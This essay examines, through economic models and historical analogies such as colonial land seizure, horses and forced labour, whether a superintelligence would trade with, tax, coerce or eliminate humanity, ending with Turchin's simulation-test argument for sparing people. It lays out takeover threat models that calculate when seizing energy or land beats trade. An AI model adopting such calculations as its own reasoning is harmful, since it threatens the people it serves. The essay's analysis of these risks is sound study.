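If each part trades for 0.05 units of research, the town can exchange a day's output of 50 parts for 2.5 units, more than the 1 unit it could have produced itself that day. The AI would have given up 5 units to make those parts, so it saves 2.5 by trading for them.

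If the town sells parts to the AI at a price π, the AI gains 0.1 − π on each part and the town gains π − 0.02, so both gain at any price between their opportunity costs of 0.02 and 0.1. The same argument applies to any two parties whose opportunity costs differ. If the AI became a million times better at making both goods, its opportunity cost would still be 0.1, and the town could still sell it parts.

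The price also affects how much the AI would lose if the town disappeared. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) points out that when one side is much larger, it makes both goods itself, and its own opportunity cost sets the price. If many AIs competed to buy parts, the price would rise to about 0.1. The town would earn 5 units of research a day, but the AIs would gain nothing from the trade. A single AI that could set the price would offer just over 0.02 and gain almost 4 units a day.

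### The energy the town uses

The example so far assumes that the AI has no use for anything the town consumes. But people need upkeep, which is the land, energy and materials that keep a population alive. If the town uses 10 MWh a day, enough for about 170 people at the world's average rate, the AI could use that energy to make 1,000 units of research, which is 400 times its gain from trade.

Let n be the number of parts the town sells each day, a the AI's opportunity cost of a part, and π the price. Let U be the energy the town uses, v the research the AI could make with each extra MWh, and k the cost of seizing and holding the energy, spread over each day the AI would have it. Trade is better for the AI than taking when

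n(a − π) + k > Uv

In the example, the left side is 2.5 + k and the right side is 1,000, so the AI prefers trade only if k is more than 997.5 units of research a day. Almost all the town's protection therefore has to come from the difficulty of attacking it.

Even if the town gave the AI all 50 parts for free, the AI would gain only 5 units of research a day. A more frugal town would still use too much energy, since the food for 170 people alone contains about 0.4 MWh a day, enough for the AI to produce 40 units of research.

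The problem is that the AI could make the town's 50 parts with 0.05 MWh. If an AI can make everything a population makes with less energy than the population uses, and has a use for the energy left over, trade alone gives it no reason to keep that population alive. Comparative advantage shows how two parties should divide the work, but not that the stronger one should leave the weaker one its energy.

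*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a similar example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one.

If the person makes 100 videos a day and the world will last only one more day, the post concludes that the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. This calculation omits the value of the trade, which saves the AI enough energy to make 50 videos. If an attempt always ended the trade and had no other downside, the AI would need a better than one in 1,000 chance of success, or better than one in 400 in the example with the town. Trade therefore makes the weaker side only slightly safer, because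 it deters only attackers that expect almost certain failure.

### What the theorem assumes

Ricardo compared trade with being left alone. If England and Portugal can't agree on a price, each goes back to making its own cloth and wine. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this requires each side to own itself and be able to refuse to trade. In the post's example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal and decides what everyone there makes. He would still want each country to do what it is relatively good at, but the Portuguese might be much worse off than before, because their alternative to working for him would be death.

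Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. He gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, for whom Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than Native Americans' land.

Europeans traded with Native Americans on a large scale, mostly for furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted shell beads called wampum as legal tender. Both sides often gained, as Ricardo's theorem predicts. But colonists still took most of the land when they wanted it for farms and had the numbers to seize it.

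### Horses

Yudkowsky also gives the example of horses. They still had a comparative advantage in something after people invented the car, but people sent them to glue factories anyway.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows how a weaker agent can have a comparative advantage and still not be worth keeping. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles with the horse and 10 with the tractor, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who has both and needs to plough three acres should use the horse for one of them, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if he earns less from those 10 ton-miles than the horse costs to keep, he is better off without the horse.

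For a long time, new technology created work for horses. A horse pulling a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, but horses were still needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. English transport employed four times as many horses in 1901 as in 1851. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly all their jobs, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak.

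Human workers have so far fared much as horses did before 1900. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling share of income paid to labour accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries it studied. This is good evidence about machines that do part of people's work, but horses also did well until a machine could do nearly all of their work.

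The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't save horses either, because farmers still had to provide stables, veterinary care and their own time.

Slaughter explains only part of the decline in American farm horses. In 1940, federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, and even at its later peak the share was less than half. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection. A population can shrink by 85% over a few decades without mass killing if its owners stop breeding replacements. An AI with a weak preference for sparing people might treat them similarly, keeping those already alive and preventing them from having children.

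*What about the horses* gives three reasons why people might fare better than horses did. People can use new tools, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People also own the AI systems, and will spend some of the income from them on things other people make. Finally, AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would have the same advantage in every job, whereas an AI might equal 1,000 human programmers but only two human economists.

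Readers of the post objected most to the last reason. An AI that was only twice as good as an economist could still replace every economist if it ran on 10 watts, since a human body needs about 100. It takes about 20 years and $300,000 to raise a new human worker, but perhaps 20 minutes to start another copy of an AI. An employer who needed one more economist would therefore start another copy, however uneven the AI's talents.

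The argument from ownership matters most of the three for people's incomes, but ownership wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence that could take what they own. In that respect, people would be like horses, which never chose to trade with their owners and couldn't leave.

### Cheaper suppliers

The AI might also find somebody else to trade with. In Yudkowsky's comparison of sunlight with $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune, people hope to earn the $77 by selling him a cookie. Even if the cookie is worth more than $77 to him, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

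In the example of the town, suppose a robot factory starts selling parts for 0.01 units of research each. The town gives up 0.02 units to make a part, so it can't match that price. But it can now do research and trade it for the factory's parts. If the AI bought 75 parts for 0.75 units of research and traded them for 1 unit of the town's research, the AI would still gain 0.25 units, and the town would get 75 parts instead of the 50 it could have made itself.

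So the town still has a comparative advantage, as Ricardo's theorem implies, but the AI's daily gain has fallen from 2.5 units to 0.25. To the AI, 10 MWh of energy is now worth 4,000 times as much as trade with the town. Every new machine that does some human job with fewer resources would tend to reduce V, and a superintelligence would have good reasons to build such machines.

### When chips are the limit

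In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every job. He still thinks most people could have well-paid work, because the supply of computing power will always be limited and people don't need computing power to live.

In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor could produce $200 an hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient instead, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human doctor can earn by doing something else, which is less than $200.

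This is consistent with the upkeep condition. If all the AI's chips are already running and it has electricity to spare, the town's 10 MWh is useless to it, so v is zero and even a small gain from trade satisfies the condition. Smith adds that turning energy into computing power is hard. By a rule of thumb known as Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

But a shortage of chips gives the AI a strong reason to build more factories, and for those it needs land, energy and materials. Smith points out that horses lost out because they competed with other uses for city land and human time, and that AI could similarly drive up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he calls this the real economic danger of AI and recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy.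 Such laws could work well against companies but would have no effect on a superintelligence that humans could no longer control.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* adds that people may waste the resources they work with. A van has the same value whoever drives it, so an owner might refuse to let a person drive it, even unpaid, if AI drivers crash less often. The same reasoning applies to a patient who needs surgery. In Smith's example, the human doctor is only less productive. If her mistakes did more than $200 worth of harm in an hour, using her would be worse than leaving the job undone.

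### Wages after human-level AI

Economists have mostly asked what would happen to wages if AI could do every job and people kept their property. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several kinds of economic model and finds that, even if no one's property is seized, full automation would greatly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income.

Restrepo explains why a wage could remain above zero in such an economy. Suppose an AI needs α units of computing power to do a worker's job, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth A. By doing the job, the worker frees that computing power for something else, so an employer would pay up to

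wage = A × α

This wage doesn't fall as the number of computers grows, but it doesn't rise with the economy either. If computing power grows without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo's figures show how far the value of human labour could fall. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to the total. Human labour could therefore be worth far less than the little Greenblatt thinks an AI would give up by sparing Earth.

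*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's current AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second. On that estimate, humanity's brains together perform at least 8,000 times as many. If AI capacity doubled every year, it would match them in 13 to 20 years. This is a crude measure, because an AI doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a person's job.

The paper's main point is that some jobs require far more computing power than others. It estimates that a language model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for reasoning tasks, whereas seeing, moving and handling objects may require far more. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 1,000 watts could do the reasoning on 10 watts or less, a tenth of what a human body uses. To match everything a brain does, an AI would need at least ten such chips and 10,000 watts. If the paper is right, people could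 still be worth paying for physical work long after they were no longer worth paying for office work. Better robots and more efficient programs would shorten that period.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than before AI, because some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. He concedes that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. But he thinks the harm would be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and people would own much of it. Both replies depend on nobody taking the zone's land by force.

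Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that scarce land and energy could eventually make wages too low to live on. He uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. An AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. Competition sets the wage equal to what one more worker would add to output.

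With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by about 94% if AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, they fall by only half. Better technology could easily make up for that, and Barnett agrees that wages might rise for years. But technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he expects AI workers to keep multiplying until wages are just enough to pay for an AI's electricity, and that may be too little to feed a person.

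Barnett guesses that the chance of this happening is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. The model leaves out the possibility that people want some things only from other people, which *You are not a horse* (2026) relies on. If AI did all the work in 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending went on things such as elder care and live performance, where human labour made up at least 30% of the value, people would still earn at least 4.5% of all income. In a much larger economy, that could be more than they earn now.

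There is some evidence that people prefer goods made by humans. In one experiment, making an artwork exclusive raised its value to buyers by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if an AI had. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods, such as a concert by human musicians, require people by definition. But AI would keep inventing new goods that compete with these. Original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market similarly fell from half to below 20% as other drinks appeared.

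Demand for human work depends on who the buyers are. People who own AI companies may want human musicians, but a superintelligence that wants to compute more digits of pi has no use for a concert. If it owned nearly everything, musicians could sell tickets only to other people, who would have little to spend.

People with low wages need not be poor if they own the machines. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation would probably make most people much better off, because they would have income from investments and a far greater variety of goods to buy. That is plausible if courts and governments continue to protect property. But according to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, the economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". A superintelligence could take people's investments, and it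 would lose little by doing so if it no longer needed their work.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks inside walls and chasing away other insects. Farmers have used them for pest control since about 400 AD.

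Grace estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. For $5, they might agree to clean the floor of a small cafeteria, whereas a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Both sides would gain, and people couldn't get the same work by force. In her view, the trade doesn't happen because people can't tell ants what work they want done or what they would pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes.

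A similar argument applies to mosquitoes. People would gladly supply them with stored cattle blood if they agreed never to bite anyone again. The mosquitoes would get a reliable meal, and people would be free of malaria. The deal is impossible because mosquitoes can't understand the offer or commit to it, not because humans are vastly more powerful.

Humans can do both, so an AI could offer them terms without having to explain its most advanced ideas. Grace points out that a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough for a useful deal with ants.

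These examples show that trade is possible despite a large gap in power, but not that it would last once the stronger side had better options. People would have to supply mosquitoes with blood every year, but would have to exterminate them only once. If the blood cost $1 million a year and people had a discount factor of 0.99, supplying it forever would cost the equivalent of $100 million today. Extermination would be the better choice if it cost less than that, unless people valued mosquitoes or the animals that eat them. With a discount factor of 0.9, extermination would have to cost less than $10 million. The more patient the stronger side is, the more it should be willing to spend to end such payments permanently.

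If people could trade with mosquitoes, they would pay them to stop doing harm rather than to make anything. A superintelligence would have that reason to pay humans only while humans could still harm it.

The stronger side can also replace its trading partner or take what it wants without agreement. People bred wolves into dogs, which are easier to live with and do what they are told, rather than negotiate with wolves for help with hunting. Ants would have something to sell because people can't yet build a robot that small and capable, but a superintelligence could probably build machines that do anything a human body can. If it couldn't, it might force people to work, much as beekeepers take honey from bees without their consent.

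Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything humans can, but she argues that it might become powerful before then. If so, people would still be useful to it for a while, just as ants would be useful to us now if they could talk. This fits Cotra and Lee's view of how much AI still depends on human workers.

### The cost of talking to slow minds

Trade also takes time and effort to arrange. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that an AI could finish many jobs faster than it could explain them to a person. Somebody would also have to find the right worker, agree on a price and check the result.

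In the town example, the AI gains 2.5 units of research a day from trade. It could produce the same amount itself with 25 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about what a 1,000-watt chip uses in a day. If the AI needed more than one such chip to give the town its orders, inspect the parts and replace the bad ones, it would do better to make the parts itself.

However, a superintelligence could have a small program that used hardly any power deal with the town. Slow conversation would then be a problem mainly for work that needed constant instruction or quick answers, and a town that made the same 50 parts every day would need little of either.

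Even people with nothing to sell could save the AI some trouble by moving out of its way. If it wanted a valley for a data centre, telling them to leave might take less effort than killing them, especially if they would fight back when attacked. They would be safe only until the AI wanted the place they had moved to.

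## Tribute and forced labour

A superintelligence that could drive people out of a valley could also force them to stay and work there without pay. Captives need food and land, as trading partners do, but their captor decides how much they get and keeps the rest of what they make. Living humans might therefore be worth more to the AI as captives than as partners, which would raise V in the first section's inequality.

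### The stationary bandit

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China, taxing people heavily and keeping much of the money. One of them, Feng Yuxiang, also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them constantly and the bandits came only occasionally. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

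A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit controls an area and expects to stay, so he takes only part of what people make. Suppose villagers would produce 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxed them, and one sack fewer for every percentage point of tax. At a 50% tax, they produce 50 sacks and the bandit gets 25. At 80%, they produce 20 and he gets 16.

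He also gains by protecting the villagers from other robbers and by digging canals. With a 50% tax he receives half of any extra harvest, so he should keep spending on canals until one more sack spent would add only two sacks to the harvest. Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest, and compares such a ruler to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle rather than to a wolf. But a rancher also sends cattle to slaughter, and may sell the whole herd if wheat would earn him more on the same land.

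A ruler who expects to last only a year has a much smaller stake. He gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. Olson concludes that a ruler with no interest in the future behaves like a roving bandit. The ruler can promise not to seize property, but no judge in his territory could enforce the promise.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Olson relies too much on assuming that such rulers maximise profit, which Stalin and Mao did not. Mao's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, many of them peasants whose grain he taxed. A superintelligence would probably pursue its goals more consistently than Mao did, but that would protect people only if their work served those goals.

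### Thompson's four cases

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's theory to a superintelligence, removing humanity's protections from the analysis one at a time. It is the latest version of the paper that the first section's zinc example came from.

While humans can still punish theft, the AI buys its zinc if it believes they would punish it for stealing. Suppose humans would lose 8 from a theft, and 5 from recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. They would punish it, so the AI trades. If they would lose 12 from punishing it, they would tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson expects people to tolerate some thefts by AI for this reason, as they tolerate some ordinary crime.

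An AI too strong to punish may still have equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people can move part of their production to a rival's territory and never return. A sufficiently patient AI therefore takes little enough that they stay. Competition restrains the AI in this way only if people can leave and the rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. East Germany lost millions of people before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and an AI that could seize all the zinc in its territory could presumably close its border more effectively.

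If there is nowhere to go, people depend on the AI's encompassing interest. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything once, s what it gets in each later period from people who have lost everything, and T what it gets in each period by taxing them. With a discount factor of γ, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

T / (1 − γ) ≥ S + sγ / (1 − γ)

which simplifies to

γ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

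Suppose seizing everything yields 100 once and 10 a period afterwards, while taxing yields 40 a period. An AI that taxes gives up 60 now to gain 30 in every later period, which is worthwhile if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or two thirds. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190, while at 0.5 taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals could make it a worse ruler. In Saklakov's model, however, impatience made an AI less likely to fight for power. Both can be right, since an impatient AI may be less likely to take over but more destructive if it does.

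A long-lived AI could still lose its territory to a rival. If an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 had a 40% chance of this each period, it should value the next period's tax at only 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, of the same amount now. That is below two thirds, so it would seize everything. Rivals can therefore give a ruler a reason to rob its people, even though they also give those people somewhere to flee.

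Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take people's zinc and has no stake in what they make later. He bases it on the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People respond by making only enough for themselves, because nobody can steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. It does so if

γ ≥ I / E

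where E is what the AI gains from trade and I is what it gets by ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring them is worth 8, the AI pays if its discount factor is at least 0.8.

This assumes that people can refuse to work. Slave-owners regularly obtained cotton that didn't exist yet by forcing people to grow it. An AI making a single quick raid might not have time for that, but one that could stay could force people to work instead of paying them.

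These four cases lead to Thompson's conclusion that the worst outcome requires punishment, flight and patience all to fail.

### Machines on the same land

Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why the AI would want zinc produced by people, but comparative advantage gives the AI no reason to leave them the land and energy they use. Thompson lets his sole ruler trade, tax or seize, but not clear people off the land and put machines there.

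Suppose machines on the same land would yield 50 a period after running costs, starting next period. Removing the people and building the machines costs 120. The AI still gets 100 at the start by seizing what people have.

| Discount factor | Tax people | Seize everything, keep people | Seize everything, build machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 430 |
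| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 4,930 |

Taxing is now the AI's best choice only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.86. A less patient AI robs people, and a more patient one replaces them. If the change cost 80 or less, taxing would never be the best choice.

Let M be the machines' yield per period. Replacing people is better than taxing them if the cost of doing so is below

(S − T) + (M − T)γ / (1 − γ)

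In the example, this limit is 150 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,050 for 0.99. Patience protects people in Thompson's model because the AI waits for their future output. Once machines can produce more than people, patience makes the AI willing to spend more on replacing people. But if machines yielded only 39 a period, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would keep the people even if the machines were free.

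Thompson's three conditions therefore do not cover a case in which people cannot punish the AI or leave, the AI is patient, and it still gets rid of them. People are safe only if their work yields more than machines would on the same land.

The best reply is that the AI may not need that land. If it could put its machines in an empty desert, it could collect 50 there and still collect 40 from the people, so it would have no reason to clear inhabited land until it ran short of empty sites. That might happen soon, since machines that covered a thousandth of the suitable empty land and doubled every year would fill the rest in ten years.

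Payment in advance also fails if the AI has little need for what people make. Suppose machines can supply most of its zinc, so trade with humans is worth only 6, while ignoring them is still worth 8. The required discount factor is then 8/6, or about 1.33, and no discount factor can be above 1. People could still refuse to work, but this would give them little leverage because the AI would already do better by ignoring them.

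In Thompson's model, the AI then leaves them alone with just enough to live on, because robbing people who have made so little zinc isn't worth the effort. But he counts only their zinc, and the AI might want the land they live on.

He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which he thinks would have little reason to steal but might harm people through pollution. In his view, people could pay it to pollute less, and would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But an AI that needed nothing from people might not want anything they could offer.

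### Settlers and Native Americans

The United States government could once buy land from Native American nations or take it by force, a choice much like the one in Thompson's model. Over about a century, it moved from mostly buying to mostly fighting. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) explained the change by the relative costs of fighting and bargaining.

Treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, according to research summarised in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Before the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. A standing army let them pass the cost to taxpayers, and its officers needed battles to win promotion. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* adds that farming nations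 in the East had clear rights to land, whereas the Plains nations followed the bison and found it harder to enforce their claims, which made bargaining more difficult.

The US government's early restraint toward Native nations came from weakness. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021) recount in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* that by 1790 the government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. It had little money and no standing army, and Native nations could ally with a European power. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war to protect a few illegal settlements would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". As the balance of power shifted in its favour, the government became less willing to bargain, and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations.

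The number of treaties is a poor measure of how freely people sold their land. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models settlers who first choose how much violence to use and then offer a price. Violence lets them pay less. Some of the violence was indirect, such as settling in ways that drove off game and spread disease. Wood (1992) also concluded, in *The elasticity of force*, that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid. A superintelligence could also describe tribute as trade.

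Settlers mostly wanted land, which they could farm themselves. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo quote the historian Patrick Wolfe, who wrote that settler colonialism "destroys to replace". Thompson's model doesn't include the option of replacing the people already there. The Cherokee were productive farmers, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. But settlers could farm the same fields, and someone had found gold there. The army later marched the Cherokee to Oklahoma.

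In Michigan, where the soil and climate attracted fewer settlers, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Native people moved west. Carlos and colleagues think the low demand for land is the likely reason.

Conquerors who lacked workers were more likely to keep the people they conquered and force them to work. Spain relied heavily on forced labour in its Latin American mines. According to Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay against federal policy, the railway engineer Grenville Dodge proposed after the American Civil War to make the Plains nations level the ground for the tracks, with soldiers to stop them from running away. The government rejected the plan. The railway companies could hire Irish and Chinese workers, who didn't need guards.

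Settlers replaced Native Americans without completely eliminating them. The 1900 census counted only about 240,000, many of them on poor land that few settlers wanted. Some Americans had also objected to killing them. A superintelligence with no moral concern would lack that restraint, and it might have a use for even the poorest land.

### When force pays

How an AI would treat people it still needed is a separate question. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who offers a worker pay for success and chooses how much force to threaten. A worker who refuses gets u − g, where u is what she could earn after escaping and g is the harm the employer would do to her first. The employer never has to offer more than u − g, so threatening force saves him money.

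Let a be the chance that the work succeeds, which rises with the worker's effort, and let η measure how expensive force is. If the cost of force rises with its square, the employer's best choice is

g = a / η

Suppose escape is worth 10 to the worker and the work succeeds 80% of the time. If η is 0.4, the employer chooses a threat of 2 and the worker's welfare is 8. If force becomes ten times cheaper, the threat rises to 20 and the worker's welfare falls to −10. Her welfare would fall further in the full model, because cheaper force also leads the employer to demand more effort.

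A superintelligence with cameras and robots everywhere could make force very cheap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that as the cost of force approaches zero, a worker's effort approaches the most she can give. At that level, her exhaustion can outweigh the value of her work.

They also find that employers use more force when workers are more productive or their output sells for more. A productive worker succeeds more often, so the employer would have to pay her more often and saves more by threatening her. Being useful keeps people alive in Thompson's model, but in this one it makes their lives worse and gives them a reason to sabotage equipment and avoid learning skills that only their employer can use.

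Scarcity does not always make workers better off. After the Black Death, serfdom declined in Western Europe, where serfs could escape to towns. In Eastern Europe, towns were fewer and weaker, and Western buyers wanted the region's grain. When population fell there, landlords used more force. The last people whose work an AI needed could be in a similar position, with highly valuable skills but nowhere to escape to.

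The model applies less well if the AI can see exactly how hard everyone is working. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that an employer who could dictate effort would use the same amount of force regardless of prices or the worker's chances elsewhere. He would still use some force, because it would let him pay less.

The kind of work also affects whether coercion is effective. According to the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea, slavery is common in work that needs effort but not in work that needs care. A guard can easily see whether someone is digging, but not whether she is cleaning a delicate lens properly. If the last human jobs involved repairing chip factories, the AI might do better to reward the workers than to threaten them.

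### Guards and revolts

Captives are worth keeping only if they produce more than they cost. Olson uses this to explain why hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves: a captive could not find enough extra food to pay for a guard. The sum for a superintelligence is

output − upkeep − guarding − (chance of revolt × damage)

Suppose captives produce 100 a period, their upkeep costs 40 and guarding them costs 10. If there is also a 1% chance each period of a revolt that would do 1,000 worth of damage, they are worth 100 − 40 − 10 − 10, or 40 a period. The AI would do better to replace them with machines, which would yield 50. If it could guard them at no cost and rule out a revolt, they would be worth 60, and it would do better to keep them. Total control could therefore help people survive, but only until machines could yield more than 60, and by Acemoglu and Wolitzky's reasoning it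 would also make their lives worse.

Subjects revolt less often than their suffering might suggest. Olson points out that a person who resists in a population of a million bears the whole risk of doing so but receives about a millionth of the benefit. Rulers from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein therefore survived even when they treated their subjects terribly. An AI that could listen to every conversation would make organising a revolt even harder.

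But a revolt could do much more damage to an AI than to a pharaoh. The people it needed most would probably run its power stations and chip factories, and would know how to wreck them. Some might also know how to build a rival AI.

That danger would eventually outweigh anything they could produce. On Restrepo's figures, all human brains together would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to the computing power the world could eventually have. Suppose there were a one in a billion chance that captives would revolt and deprive the AI of a billionth of that power. The expected loss would be one part in 10¹⁸, at least 100 million times what their brains could add. Forced labour makes sense mainly for a young superintelligence that still lacks machines for some jobs.

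How long that lasts depends on whether Cotra or Lee is right about robots, and could be from a few years to many decades. An AI that expected it to be short would have little reason to look after its workers, even if it was patient about everything else. Suppose people working at a bearable pace yield 40 units a period for as long as the AI needs them, while working them to death yields 60 units a period for five periods and then nothing. Ignoring discounting, the harsher choice yields 300 units in total, so it is better for the AI if machines will be ready in fewer than seven and a half periods.

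Sugar planters in the Caribbean made a similar calculation when they could buy new captives cheaply, because an encompassing interest protects workers only if they are expensive to replace. Slave ships brought more than two million Africans to Britain's Caribbean colonies, but fewer than 800,000 enslaved people were living there when Britain began to free them in 1834.

### Survival as a captive

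Thompson accepts that the sole ruler in his model could just as well be a slave-owner. He argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and would avoid torture if it lowered output. He calls this "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", but it would not prevent profitable cruelty, which slave-owners used routinely. It would also not protect people too old or ill to work, unless caring for them made others work harder.

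The AI would decide how many children were born and what they learned. It might breed people to be obedient. Captivity would then change humanity, and later generations might no longer want to be free.

Human slavery ended partly because other people fought it. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom in a war that lasted more than a decade, and the Union army ended slavery in the American South. Olson notes that autocrats often lose power in succession crises. A sole superintelligence might face no outside army and need no successor, so it could keep people captive for as long as it found them useful.

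Whether forced labour would be better than extinction depends on how bad the captives' lives were. If a typical life was worse than not living, every new generation would add to the harm, and a thousand years of captivity could involve far more suffering than the death of everyone now alive. Survival would still leave some chance of rescue, for example by a rival AI that cared about people. A longer captivity would give rescuers more time but also mean more suffering. If captivity was short, it would probably be because the AI had built machines to do the work, and it would then have no economic reason to let the captives live.

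## Sparing others because of what the agent cannot know

A superintelligence that had replaced its last human workers would have no economic use for people, and it might see nobody able to punish it for killing them. But it couldn't be certain that nobody could, and that doubt might lead it to spare them. Similarly, a cashier alone in a shop may decide against stealing from the till because there might be a hidden camera, even if she thinks there probably isn't one.

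Alexey Turchin of the Foundation Science for Life Extension wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) to try to give a future AI doubts of this kind. He addressed the AI directly and expected it to read the message while it was still improving itself. A revised version (Turchin, 2021) offers about 40 reasons to spare humanity, most of them meant to persuade even an AI that cares only about paperclips. Turchin calls the message a last line of defence and guesses that publishing it improves humanity's chance of survival by about 1%.

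### A test the AI might fail

His main argument is that the AI may be in a simulation, a computer model of a world so detailed that a mind inside can't tell it from the real one. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of their own history, most of the minds that seem to live in that history are simulated. The arrival of the first superintelligence would be an obvious event to simulate, partly to see how the AI treated its makers.

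Let c be the share of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing people, and let e be the chance that killing them would fail a test and cost it everything. Sparing them leaves it with 1 − c, and killing them leaves it with 1 − e on average. It should spare them when

e > c

Turchin estimates at least a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test is about violence towards its makers. Together, these give at least a 0.5% chance that the AI is being tested for such violence. He estimates that sparing people would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so the chance of being tested is at least 5,000 times the share of resources it would give up.

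The three percentages are guesses, but c is so small that they could be badly wrong without changing the result. If each were a hundred times too high, e would still be one in 200 million. Greenblatt estimates that an AI would probably give up at most a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing Earth, which is a fifth of that figure. The share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth is about a tenth of it. The argument is much weaker for an impatient AI, which might count a month's delay as a bigger loss than Turchin's 0.5%.

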